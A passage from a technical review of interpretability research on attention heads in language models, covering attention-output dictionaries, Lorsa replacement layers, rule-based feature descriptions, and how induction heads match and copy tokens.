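In a further comparison, they trained an encoder as a sparse autoencoder, with no information about attention, and then tried to move its features through single heads. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those trained with the movement included, and at most levels of sparsity the error was no lower. This suggests that what an attention layer moves is linked to where it moves it, so a dictionary that ignores movement may split the layer's output into the wrong features.

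Multi-token transcoders still use the original heads' attention patterns. A feature can show that information about the right answer to a multiple-choice question moved to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to that answer. Explaining that requires either analysing the original heads' QK circuits or training new ones.

### Lorsa: a replacement with its own QK circuits

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried training a layer of many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some heads were interpretable, but the results were messy, and they suspected that the training was poorly tuned. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar idea to work at scale, using a method called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. The final version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR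 2026.

A Lorsa layer consists of thousands of units. Unit $u$ reads a single number from each earlier position, using a vector $w_v^u$, and writes along a single direction $w_o^u$. Its activation is

$$z^u_i = \sum_j A^{g(u)}_{ij}\, \big(w_v^u \cdot x_j\big)$$

where $g(u)$ is the group that the unit belongs to. All the units in a group share one learned QK circuit and so have the same attention pattern. At each position, Lorsa keeps only the $K$ units with the largest activations and adds up their outputs:

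$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^u_i\, w_o^u$$

He and colleagues replaced every attention layer of two models with Lorsa. They trained it on 800 million tokens for each model to match the original layer's output from the same input, with squared error as the only objective.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
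| Learned QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Units active per token ($K$) | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

He et al. would have preferred QK circuits that each compare one query direction with one key direction. But reconstruction became much worse when the query and key vectors had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads. As a compromise, they share full-sized QK circuits, which takes the same number of parameters as using one-direction circuits without sharing.

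As a result, a group of units closely resembles an ordinary attention head, except that only a few of its output directions are active at a time. To check whether Lorsa had just copied the original QK circuits, the researchers compared three ways of setting the QK weights. Training from random values left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.2% when training started from the original weights and 12.4% when the original weights were kept fixed. They concluded that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original weights do not contain. But the gain is only about one percentage point, and the training objective doesn't compare Lorsa's attention patterns with the original ones, so a unit could produce the right output by attending to a different token.

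Lorsa generally reconstructs an attention layer's output with more error than a sparse autoencoder does. As He and colleagues point out, the autoencoder's task is easier because it only has to reproduce its own input. The two methods' errors also correlate across tokens, which suggests that both miss some of the same structure.

To test interpretability, GPT-4o described each unit from its strongest examples and then predicted its behaviour from the description. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher than attention-output features in 6, lower in 3, and tied in 15. About half the units were estimated to come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more.

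The units included finer-grained versions of known heads, such as induction and name-mover heads. Others handled arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. On "36+62=", three units together carried the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

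However, most Lorsa units and most attention-output features never became active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) partly attributes this to initialising them at random when attention outputs lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace of the output space. Initialising each group of Lorsa units with one original head's QK weights, and inside the subspace that head uses, sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction.

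### Describing a feature by rules

People usually describe a unit or feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived descriptions from the weights instead. They trained a separate dictionary on each head's output in GPT-2 small and related its features to those of an existing dictionary for the head's input.

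For an output feature with encoder vector $u$, an input feature $k$ at the attended token, and an input feature $q$ at the current token, they compute two numbers:

$$\text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u \qquad \text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

The attention score here is the prompt-independent coefficient of a feature pair. If the attention score and the value score are both high, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, written $[k] \ldots [q] \rightarrow u$. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". If the attention score is high but the value score is low or negative, the pair gives an absence rule, which suppresses the output. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would suppress "English" in this way. When promoting and suppressing pairs compete, the result can depend on how often each occurs, which Friedman and colleagues call a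 counting rule.

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of key and query features. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much a small change in the pair's attention score would change the output feature on sample text.

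They tested the skip-gram rules by predicting that a feature would be active whenever any rule on its list matched. About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. Ranking rules by their effect on sample text found more true activations with fewer rules than ranking by weights, but produced more false alarms. Accuracy was lower in later layers, where features needed more rules.

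The positive examples in this test were the texts that activated each feature most, and the negative examples were random texts in which the feature was inactive. Random texts rarely contain near misses, so the test would often fail to penalise a rule that is too broad.

One first-layer feature is active on "com" at the end of web addresses, and the corresponding skip-gram rule pairs "com" with an earlier "://". But if "twitter" also appears, it suppresses the feature, mainly by taking attention away from "://". The attention score for "twitter" is higher than for "://" (0.097 against 0.079), while its value score is close to zero (−0.007 against 0.119).

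Direct feature attribution would barely show this effect. Suppose that "://" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value of 1, and every other token has a value of zero, so the feature's activation is 0.6. Adding "twitter", with a value of −0.06 and half of the attention, lowers the weight on "://" to 0.3 and the activation to 0.27. The attribution for "twitter" is only −0.03, although adding it lowered the activation by 0.33.

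Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. To test whether distractors cause the suppression, they added up to four copies of the distractor word to the start of texts that matched a first-layer rule. The output feature became weaker with each copy.

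They found only a few counting rules. One first-layer feature becomes more active as the word "games" recurs. Attention weights sum to one, but a head can still count if it attends to the start-of-text marker by default, because each additional "games" reduces the marker's share of the attention.

The method assumes that the key feature that attracts attention also supplies the content the head copies. Induction uses two different features for this. At "Sally", the query matches "previous token was Aunt", but the head copies "current token is Sally". A rule with one key feature cannot describe both. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the two features may differ and leave rules that separate them to future work.

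### The objection to one-direction outputs

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues argue that this splits behaviours that would be easier to understand whole. For example, an induction head that copies whatever followed the last "Aunt" must be able to write "Sally", "Jane" or any other token, so its OV circuit needs many output directions. A dictionary of one-direction units needs a separate unit for each token or group of tokens, even though the rule for where to attend is the same. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of "next token by induction" features, which fit this description.

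Shared attention patterns offer a way to regroup the split features. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features in their transcoders clustered strongly by head loading vector, and several often had nearly identical loadings. But cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no clear division between narrow behaviours that need one direction and broad ones that need many, so there is no obvious point at which to stop merging.

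Their earlier replacement layer was meant to let training decide. It penalised each head by

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, a rough measure of how many directions it uses. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and let every singular value be 1. Sixteen unrelated skip-gram rules cost 16 as separate heads but $(16 \times 16)^{0.75} = 64$ in a single head, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head that uses 16 directions for matching and 16 for copying also costs 64. Splitting its output among 16 heads, each of which still needs all 16 matching directions, costs $16 \times 16^{0.75} = 128$, so the penalty favours keeping it whole. The training problems meant that Jermyn and colleagues never established whether this works in practice.

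Luger and colleagues also object that Lorsa's QK circuits remain hard to interpret. Each circuit compares vectors of 64 or 128 dimensions, as an original head does, so learning new circuits does not by itself reveal what they match on. Jermyn and colleagues had separately tried to rebuild attention patterns from simpler parts, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. They could not match the patterns well with a reasonably small number of active parts, and suspected that no such decomposition exists.

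The Lorsa paper predates the objection by a year but concedes much of the point about QK circuits. It lists the shared, full-sized QK circuits as a significant limitation and questions whether units that share one can be understood independently. It also suggests that some operations may need several query-key directions, since induction has to match many different previous tokens. On output directions, the paper's defence is that units in the same group often do related but distinct jobs, which would justify describing them separately. But it found no clear connection between the units in other groups.

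He and colleagues investigated what a Lorsa QK circuit responds to by removing one input feature from the query or key side, recomputing the attention pattern, and measuring how much it changed. They scored each feature by its largest change over a million tokens, which identifies features that can redirect attention but doesn't measure how often they do. In a two-layer model, they also expanded Lorsa's attention scores into feature pairs, as Ge and colleagues had done for ordinary heads, and recovered a complete induction circuit. In larger models, their early attempts to find Lorsa units that work together in this way, with one changing another's queries or keys, failed.

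## Induction: what the query and the key match on

Induction is a useful first test of these decompositions because researchers already had a precise account of it, in which the query and the key match on identical tokens. QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku also show matches on broader properties, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle.

### The original two-step account

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later reaches A again. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads in a small model with two layers and no MLPs predict that B will follow. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at B records that the preceding token was A. In the second layer, an induction head at the later A forms a query from the current token. This query matches the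 key at B, and the head copies B to the output.

Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, and mark the previous-token head's matrices with $p$. If that head attends only to the preceding position, the induction head's attention score includes the term

$$e_{t_i}^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K \left(W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\right) e_{t_{j-1}}$$

The query-key match compares the current token, $t_i$, with the token before the key position, $t_{j-1}$. It does not depend on B, the token at the key position, which matters only to the OV circuit that copies it. The head can therefore repeat any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

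For this to work, the matrix between the two embeddings has to give high scores when a token is paired with itself. Matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues tend to do this. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their model's induction heads, this matrix and the OV circuit both had strongly positive eigenvalues.

A one-layer model cannot perform induction in this way, because no earlier head has told the key at B what came before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the previous position's key:

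$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models barely learn to do. Two-layer models with the change reached the same stage earlier in training.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that can produce the same attention pattern. An earlier head attends from the later A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The query and key then match on position, and the key at B does not need to contain any information about A.

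Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides, need a third variant. Every blank has the same embedding, so the query cannot come from the current token. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) splits the scores of induction heads in six such models by which earlier components supplied the query and the key. The largest term matched information about neighbouring tokens that first-layer heads had written at both the blank and the source position. It reached between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. These heads still match on tokens, but an earlier head has to help build the query as well as the key.

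### Evidence from repeated random tokens

Tracing weights in this way was impractical in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. An induction head must attend from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time (prefix matching), and must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The prefix-matching score, often called the induction score, is the average attention weight from the repeated tokens to those earlier tokens. Because the sequence is random, a high score can't be explained by the head attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next.

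Ablation supported the account in small models. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed, and measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of this improvement seemed to come from induction heads. They did not run these ablations on their largest models.

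In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a replication that tested the two steps more directly. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with simple rules and compared the resulting loss with the loss from ablating the same head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token in the text and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. These rules left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained. The replication is also valuable because Elhage and colleagues later found a software bug and had to correct their diagram of which heads fed into which.

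Larger models gave clearer evidence that induction heads match on more than exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, all of which passed the random-token test for prefix matching.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attended to the word that came next in an earlier version of the same sentence in another language. The pattern-matching head was tested on lines that followed one of four templates, such as a month and an animal, and each template had its own label. From "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same template, rather than to "grey bird", which repeats a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct earlier positions.

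Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads use the same mechanism but match on more abstract features. They could not reverse-engineer the heads to check.

### What raised the score at "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues had the tools to look at those features. For the Aunt Sally prompt, they investigated why heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally", and how information about "Aunt" had reached "Sally". In the original account, the induction head attends to "Sally" and the previous-token head moves the information about "Aunt" there.

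They first traced back from the prediction "Sally" and from "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt". Both received input from features at the first "Sally" through a small set of heads, which they identified from the head loadings. The QK attributions for these heads had two main parts. One raised the score of any name, and the other raised the score of names of aunts and uncles.

Of the two matches, only the aunt-or-uncle one could favour "Sally" over another person's name. The prompt contains no other personal name, so it doesn't test this preference.

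The aunt-or-uncle feature partly fits the original account because it depends on the preceding token. "Sally" is marked as an aunt's name only by the "Aunt" before it, so an earlier head still has to move that information forward. But the match is looser than in the original account, which requires identical tokens. A feature that covers both aunts and uncles would also raise the score between a query at "Aunt" and a name after "Uncle".

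### How "Aunt" reached "Sally"

For the earlier step, Kamath and colleagues examined the links in the attribution graph from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong links passed through the same group of heads. These heads' attention scores came mainly from a query feature for "first name" paired with a key feature for "title before a name", which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr."

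This looks quite different from a head that attends one position back regardless of the tokens. But Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position in this analysis, and they expect it to matter. In "Mr. Jones met Aunt Sally", the title match could raise the attention scores from "Sally" to "Mr." and "Aunt" equally, yet "Sally" should attend to "Aunt", the more recent title.

The attributions therefore do not distinguish between two kinds of head. One attends to the preceding token by default, and more strongly when that token is a title. The other attends to the nearest title, even if a word or two comes between it and the name. In "Aunt Sally" the title is also the preceding token, so both heads would attend to it. Comparing "Aunt Sally" with "Aunt dear old Sally" would help distinguish them.

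### Removing the match from the keys

Kamath and colleagues tested the first finding by multiplying the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" by a chosen factor. They did this only when computing the keys for heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all heads in the model. They left the values unchanged, so a head that still attended to "Sally" could still copy it.

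Removing the features from the keys stopped the induction completely. The model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally", so it still represented that an aunt's name should come next but no longer retrieved the right one from the text.

The experiment also used negative factors, which reverse a feature's contribution to the score. Suppose that the general pull towards names contributes 1.5 to the score at "Sally", the aunt-or-uncle match contributes 3, and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. "Sally" then gets an attention weight of about 0.82. With a factor of 0 on the match, the score falls to 1.5 and the weight to about 0.18. With a factor of −1, the score is −1.5 and the weight is about 0.01, which is less than each of the other tokens gets. A factor of 0 is therefore the clearest test of whether a head needs the feature.

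The intervention is strong evidence for the key side of the explanation, at least on this prompt, but weaker evidence for the query side. Changing a key feature changes every term that contains it, including the one that pairs it with the query bias. The induction would therefore also have stopped if these heads always favoured names of aunts and uncles, whatever the current token was. Showing that the second "Aunt" matters requires changing the query as well.

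The number of heads involved is also uncertain, because other heads can compensate. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many to get the same result. They suspect a "hydra" effect, in which one head stops attending to "Sally" and a head in a later layer starts attending there instead.

If so, the smaller number is probably closer to how many heads drove the induction in the original run, while the larger one includes heads that act mainly as backups. Freezing their patterns makes the steered heads' contribution easier to see, but it also prevents the model from responding as it normally would. Both numbers depend on the prompt and on the cut-off for a high loading. Kamath and colleagues left the effect for future work.

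### Two matches in one head

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a match on the word "Aunt" is hard to separate from a match on the idea of an aunt. The two are easier to separate in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, where Kamath and colleagues found two matches that contributed independently. One pairs "Mary" with "token after Mary", the same match as in the original account, and the other pairs aunt-or-uncle features in the query and the key.

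The weak cross terms between the two matches rule out a single comparison. To see why, arrange the contributions in a matrix, with query features as rows and key features as columns. With invented numbers, it might be

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first row is "Mary", the first column is "token after Mary", and the second row and column are the aunt-or-uncle features.

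A head that compared only one query direction with one key direction would produce a matrix of rank one. Each entry would be a product $u_m v_n$, where $u_m$ is how far query feature $m$ points along the query direction and $v_n$ is how far key feature $n$ points along the key direction. This would make the product of the two diagonal entries equal to the product of the two cross terms:

$$(u_1 v_1)(u_2 v_2) = (u_1 v_2)(u_2 v_1)$$

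If the matrix had rank one with 3 and 2 on the diagonal, the cross terms would have to multiply to 6, for example by both being about 2.4, so they could not both be close to zero. Large diagonal entries with weak cross terms therefore mean that the matrix has rank at least two, and that the head makes at least two separate comparisons.

The true rank is probably higher. Kamath and colleagues found several other independent interactions, including one between the query bias and general name features. They call the two-match account a major simplification.

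The "Mary" match distinguished the two aunts in the earlier invented example, but if the text also mentions a neighbour called Mary Jones, the aunt-or-uncle match is needed to tell "Sue" from "Jones". Both names follow "Mary", so the token match adds 3 to each one's attention score. The aunt-or-uncle match adds another 2 for "Sue", which makes its attention weight about 7.4 times that of "Jones" ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). A head with only the token match would attend to both equally.

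### Matching on a rhyme

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads in the same model by computing the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. They found induction heads throughout the model. Heads in early layers often copied after exact matches, while heads in middle layers made looser matches, which Luger and colleagues call fuzzy induction. The induction score does not measure fuzzy induction because it counts only cases where the same token occurs twice.

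In one text, a fuzzy head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The main QK attribution paired a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in the original account, the key represents what came just before the attended token and the query represents the current token, but here they match on sound.

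The OV circuit did ordinary copying. It turned "current token is a line break" into "say a line break", so the head predicted that the line would end after "gleam" as it had after "dream". Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit.

That conclusion may not extend to every fuzzy head. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues studied had a low copying score, and a head that copied the attended word unchanged would produce the wrong language. Scherlis also found that the OV circuits of his induction heads did some fuzzy matching between words with similar meanings.

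The rhyme explanation is based on attributions for one pair of positions, and no intervention was done to test it. "Gleam" and "dream" also share their last three letters, so this example can't show whether the head responds to sound or spelling. A rhyme with a different spelling, such as "gleam" and "theme", would be a better test.

The same head also made exact matches in this text, attending from the end of one "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy heads that matched words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items at the same position in two lists. Fuzzy matching therefore also occurs outside the Aunt Sally prompt, although they describe these cases in much less detail.

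### Whether token matching still holds

These findings mostly extend the token-matching account. The match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" is direct evidence of the original mechanism in a much larger model, and the aunt-or-uncle match still relies on an earlier head to move information forward. But the findings also show that a head with a high induction score can match on more than identical tokens.

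The random-token test could not have revealed this, because random sequences are designed to contain no related words or rhymes for a head to match on. A head can pass only by matching on something specific to the repeated tokens. Passing shows that a head can do this, but it may also match on other things in ordinary text.

The reanalysis has the opposite weakness, because the second "Aunt" matches the first in both token and meaning, and a single comparison cannot separate the two. The detailed evidence for matching on meaning also comes from a few prompts in one model. A stronger test would use texts that mention Aunt Sally, Uncle Tom and an unrelated Mr. Jones before ending in "Aunt". The difference in attention between "Sally" and "Tom" would measure the effect of matching the exact word, and the difference between "Tom" and "Jones" would measure the effect of the broader family category.

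Exact repetition predicts attention in ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures attention across 192 million pairs of positions in the open model Mistral-7B. A token gets more than twice as much attention when the two tokens before it match the two most recent tokens than when only the one before it matches. But repeated phrases also repeat their meaning, so this does not show which features produced the extra attention.

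Ablation can separate the two in larger samples. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified one set of heads that copies single tokens and another that copies whole words or names made of several tokens. They ablated each set in four open models on 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing the word-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms without affecting exact copying. The model could copy lists of English words after either ablation, which suggests that each set of heads can support this task without the other. The results were similar in two of the other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

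These ablations show that exact copying and copying by meaning can fail separately, but they do not show what the word-copying heads match on. Feucht and colleagues identified those heads with prompts in which the same random tokens came before both mentions of the word. A head could therefore find the word through an exact token match and then copy its meaning. The fuzziness would then be in the OV circuit, whereas in the rhyme head it is in the QK circuit.

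## Induction: how several heads divide the work

Language models have more induction heads than they seem to need. Olsson and colleagues first noticed this when they scored heads on repeated random tokens. One head that reliably attends to the right token would be enough to pass that test, but GPT-2 small has two such heads in layer 5 and others in later layers. They all appear to do the same job on random tokens.

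One possible reason a model has several induction heads is that different heads copy different things. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim, presumably because the heads that copy whole words still worked. This does not explain why a model has several heads that copy single tokens, so Kissane and colleagues compared the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small to see whether they differ in what they need to match.

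### Long and short prefixes

The two heads are 5.1 and 5.5, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. For each head, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten attention-output features that it contributes to most. Many of the features for 5.1 were active only when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. In "A B C … A B", for example, the repeated prefix "A B" has length two and the predicted token is C. These results suggested that 5.1 specialises in long prefixes and 5.5 in short ones.

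They then tested the idea without the dictionary by measuring each head's induction score on random sequences with repeated stretches of different lengths. With a prefix of one token, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 about 0.7. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7, while head 5.5's rose much less sharply. Head 5.1 also directly added far more to the logit of the right token once the prefix was long, while head 5.5 added roughly the same amount at every length.

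Random sequences are unusual inputs, so another test used real examples of long prefixes from the training data, with A replaced by a random token so that only B still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. A final test used cases from ordinary text where either head gave an attention weight of at least 0.3 to a token other than the start-of-text marker. In these cases, head 5.1 mostly responded to long prefixes and head 5.5 to single-token matches.

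These tests agree well, and most of them would have worked without a trained dictionary. The idea of varying the prefix length came from the dictionary. The standard induction score cannot separate the two heads because it averages over repeated sequences in which nearly every position has a long matching prefix.

Attention-output features do not explain why head 5.1 needs the longer match. Earlier heads must move information about A to the second B and to C, so that 5.1's query and key both include it. The two matches could then add to the attention score separately, without a strict rule that requires both. Suppose each matching token adds 3 to the score at C, the start-of-text marker has a score of 4, and everything else is negligible. The head then gives C a weight of 0.27 after one match and 0.88 after two. If each match added 5 instead, the weights would be 0.73 and nearly 1. These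 two invented heads use the same rule with different strengths, but the first looks like a long-prefix specialist and the second like a short-prefix one. QK attributions for the two real heads could show whether their matches add up in this way.

A model could benefit from having both kinds of head. A token such as "of" has usually appeared before with many different continuations, so a match on it alone is weak evidence about what comes next. A match on two tokens is more reliable but less common. Having both kinds of head could also contribute to the extra attention that two-token matches receive in Mistral-7B.

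Not every model divides the work this way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found that two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers both performed long-prefix induction. That model is much smaller than GPT-2 small and has a different architecture, and either could explain the different result. The comparison in GPT-2 small also covers only two heads, and prefix length may not explain why the model has its other induction heads.

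### Induction as one job among several

The label "induction head" may also make these heads sound more alike than they are, because many of them do other things as well. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and labelled one layer-9 head as copying tokens, usually names, "with some induction". They described two heads in layers 7 and 10 as doing, or possibly doing, a non-standard form of induction.

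Their estimate that about 90% of heads have several roles comes from sorting the heads by how closely their top ten features were related.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the first row. Counting the second row as single-role heads would lower it to about 85%.

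Kissane and colleagues describe their figure for heads with several roles as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features are related could have other roles further down the list. But the figure can also be too high. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic or context of a text and raise the probability of words that fit it. The annotator classed the head as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated, although tracking context could count as a single role. The method also ranks features by how much of their direction a head supplies, which is only a rough guide to what the head does most.

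For one head, 10.2, they checked the result without the dictionary. Its features suggested two unrelated jobs: repeating a digit from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 hurt the model's predictions most. This is good evidence for that head, but they did not repeat the test for the other 129.

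### A feature for "board"

Attention-output features divide induction differently, by the token that comes next. The "board" feature in a two-layer model is the best-studied case. Its strong activations closely fit a simple rule for when induction predicts "board" as the next token, but two other descriptions might fit the same examples.

To rule out that the feature responds to induction in general, whatever the next token is, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The feature was active only where "board" came next. They then tested whether it is active whenever the model expects "board", with or without a repetition, using a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board". The feature stayed inactive until they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

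They also traced what activates the feature and what it affects. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. When the feature was strongly active, more than 99.9% of the variance came from earlier "board" tokens, as expected if an induction head is copying them. Removing the feature mainly harmed predictions of "board", with 82% of the total increase in the model's loss coming from places where "board" was the correct next token.

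Weak activations fit the rule less well. Some were not predicted by the rule but looked like fuzzy induction for "board", which the rule did not cover because it required an exact match. Others may have occurred because the dictionary has only about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If a token X has no "say X by induction" feature, the dictionary has to approximate that feature by combining others.

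### Searching for more

To find similar features automatically, Kissane and colleagues selected the 586 features that received at least 60% of their direction from head 1.6. For each feature, they found the token whose logit it raised most and took 200 texts containing that token. The feature should be inactive before the token's first appearance and active before later appearances that follow the same preceding token. A feature passed if it behaved this way more than 60% of the time.

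Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed. As a control, the researchers tested 500 features that received less than 10% of their direction from head 1.6, and only 3 passed. They call the search a crude proof of concept that has both false positives and false negatives. For example, another head in the same layer also does some induction, so the 60% cut-off would miss features that depend mainly on that head.

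The difference between 77% and 0.6% shows that the features tied to head 1.6 mostly perform induction. It is weaker evidence that each feature is specific to one token. A feature that was active in every case of induction would often pass too, because the test covers only the token that the feature promotes most. The random-sequence test rules this out for the "board" feature, but the automatic search did not include a similar test for the other features.

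Even if all 450 features are specific to different tokens, they cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. Induction heads can copy tokens from random sequences, so head 1.6 is unlikely to be limited to those tokens. Which tokens get a feature probably depends on token frequency and dictionary size as well as on the head.

### Induction units in a replacement layer

Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of one-direction units, produced similar results with a different training method. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found units for induction on "ve" and "you", and others for broader groups such as last names and abbreviations. One unit performs induction in Italian text, and another after "and" or "with".

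They looked for such units with path patching, excluding any effect that passed through other attention heads. They also used a quicker estimate, the dot product of a unit's output with the gradient of the correct token's logit. Both methods measure how much a unit affects the prediction on the chosen prompts, but they don't test the GPT-4o descriptions, such as "induction for last names", on text where the unit might not behave as described.

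Lorsa's "you" unit adds to the account from attention-output features. It reads mainly from a feature for "current token is you or your" and raises the logits of several tokens that spell "you". The unit has a QK circuit, which it shares with other units, so He and colleagues could also examine what makes it attend there. On the query side, the main features have the form "current token is X", where X is a word that often comes before "you", such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, they have the form "previous token is X and current token is you".

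The original induction account includes the match on X but not the "you" on the key side, because in that account the attended token affects only what the head copies. The "you" may result from how the researchers took their measurements. They measured the effect of removing each feature at positions where the unit was active, and at those positions the attended token is almost always "you". A key feature that combines X with "you" would therefore appear in the results even if the QK circuit responded only to X. Comparing the unit's attention from a later "thank" to the "you" in "thank you" and the "God" in "thank God" would show whether the QK circuit also responds to "you".

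The last-names unit can make last names more likely, but it can't by itself favour "Potter" over "Granger". Each Lorsa unit writes along a single direction, so it raises the same set of tokens in the same proportions whichever token it attends to. Other units have to supply the information about which name to copy, so one case of copying a name may involve several Lorsa units where the original model needed only one head.

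He and colleagues also estimated which original heads each unit came from, by projecting its output onto the outputs of those heads and averaging over more than a million tokens. The "you" unit drew about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads. But when they used path patching to measure each head's contribution to induction as a whole, 5.0 scored 4.00 and 5.7 only 0.62. So a head that contributes little to induction overall can still supply about half of it for a particular token.

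### Repeating part of a token

Most of these units are narrower versions of the original induction head. The final version of the Lorsa paper adds a different type, called subtoken induction heads because they work at the level of characters. In the paper's example, the text contains " Marion" and later "M", and the unit predicts "arion".

The example depends on how the tokenizer splits words. " Marion", with the leading space, is a single token, but without the space the name may be split into "M" and "arion". Ordinary induction cannot complete the split name because neither token has appeared before, and the usual induction score would miss this case for the same reason.

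The query at "M" therefore has to match the first letter of " Marion" itself, rather than the token before it, so no earlier head needs to move anything forward. The unit must also write only the rest of the word, because copying " Marion" unchanged would give "M Marion". The rhyme head in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly matches on a property of the word's form, but its OV circuit does ordinary copying.

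The example doesn't show how general the mechanism is. The model might represent the spelling of each token and compute what remains after the first letter, or it might have learned from training data that " Marion" and "M" + "arion" are the same name. Invented names that the tokenizer splits the same way would help distinguish these explanations, because the model could not have learned their alternative tokenizations.

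### One behaviour or many

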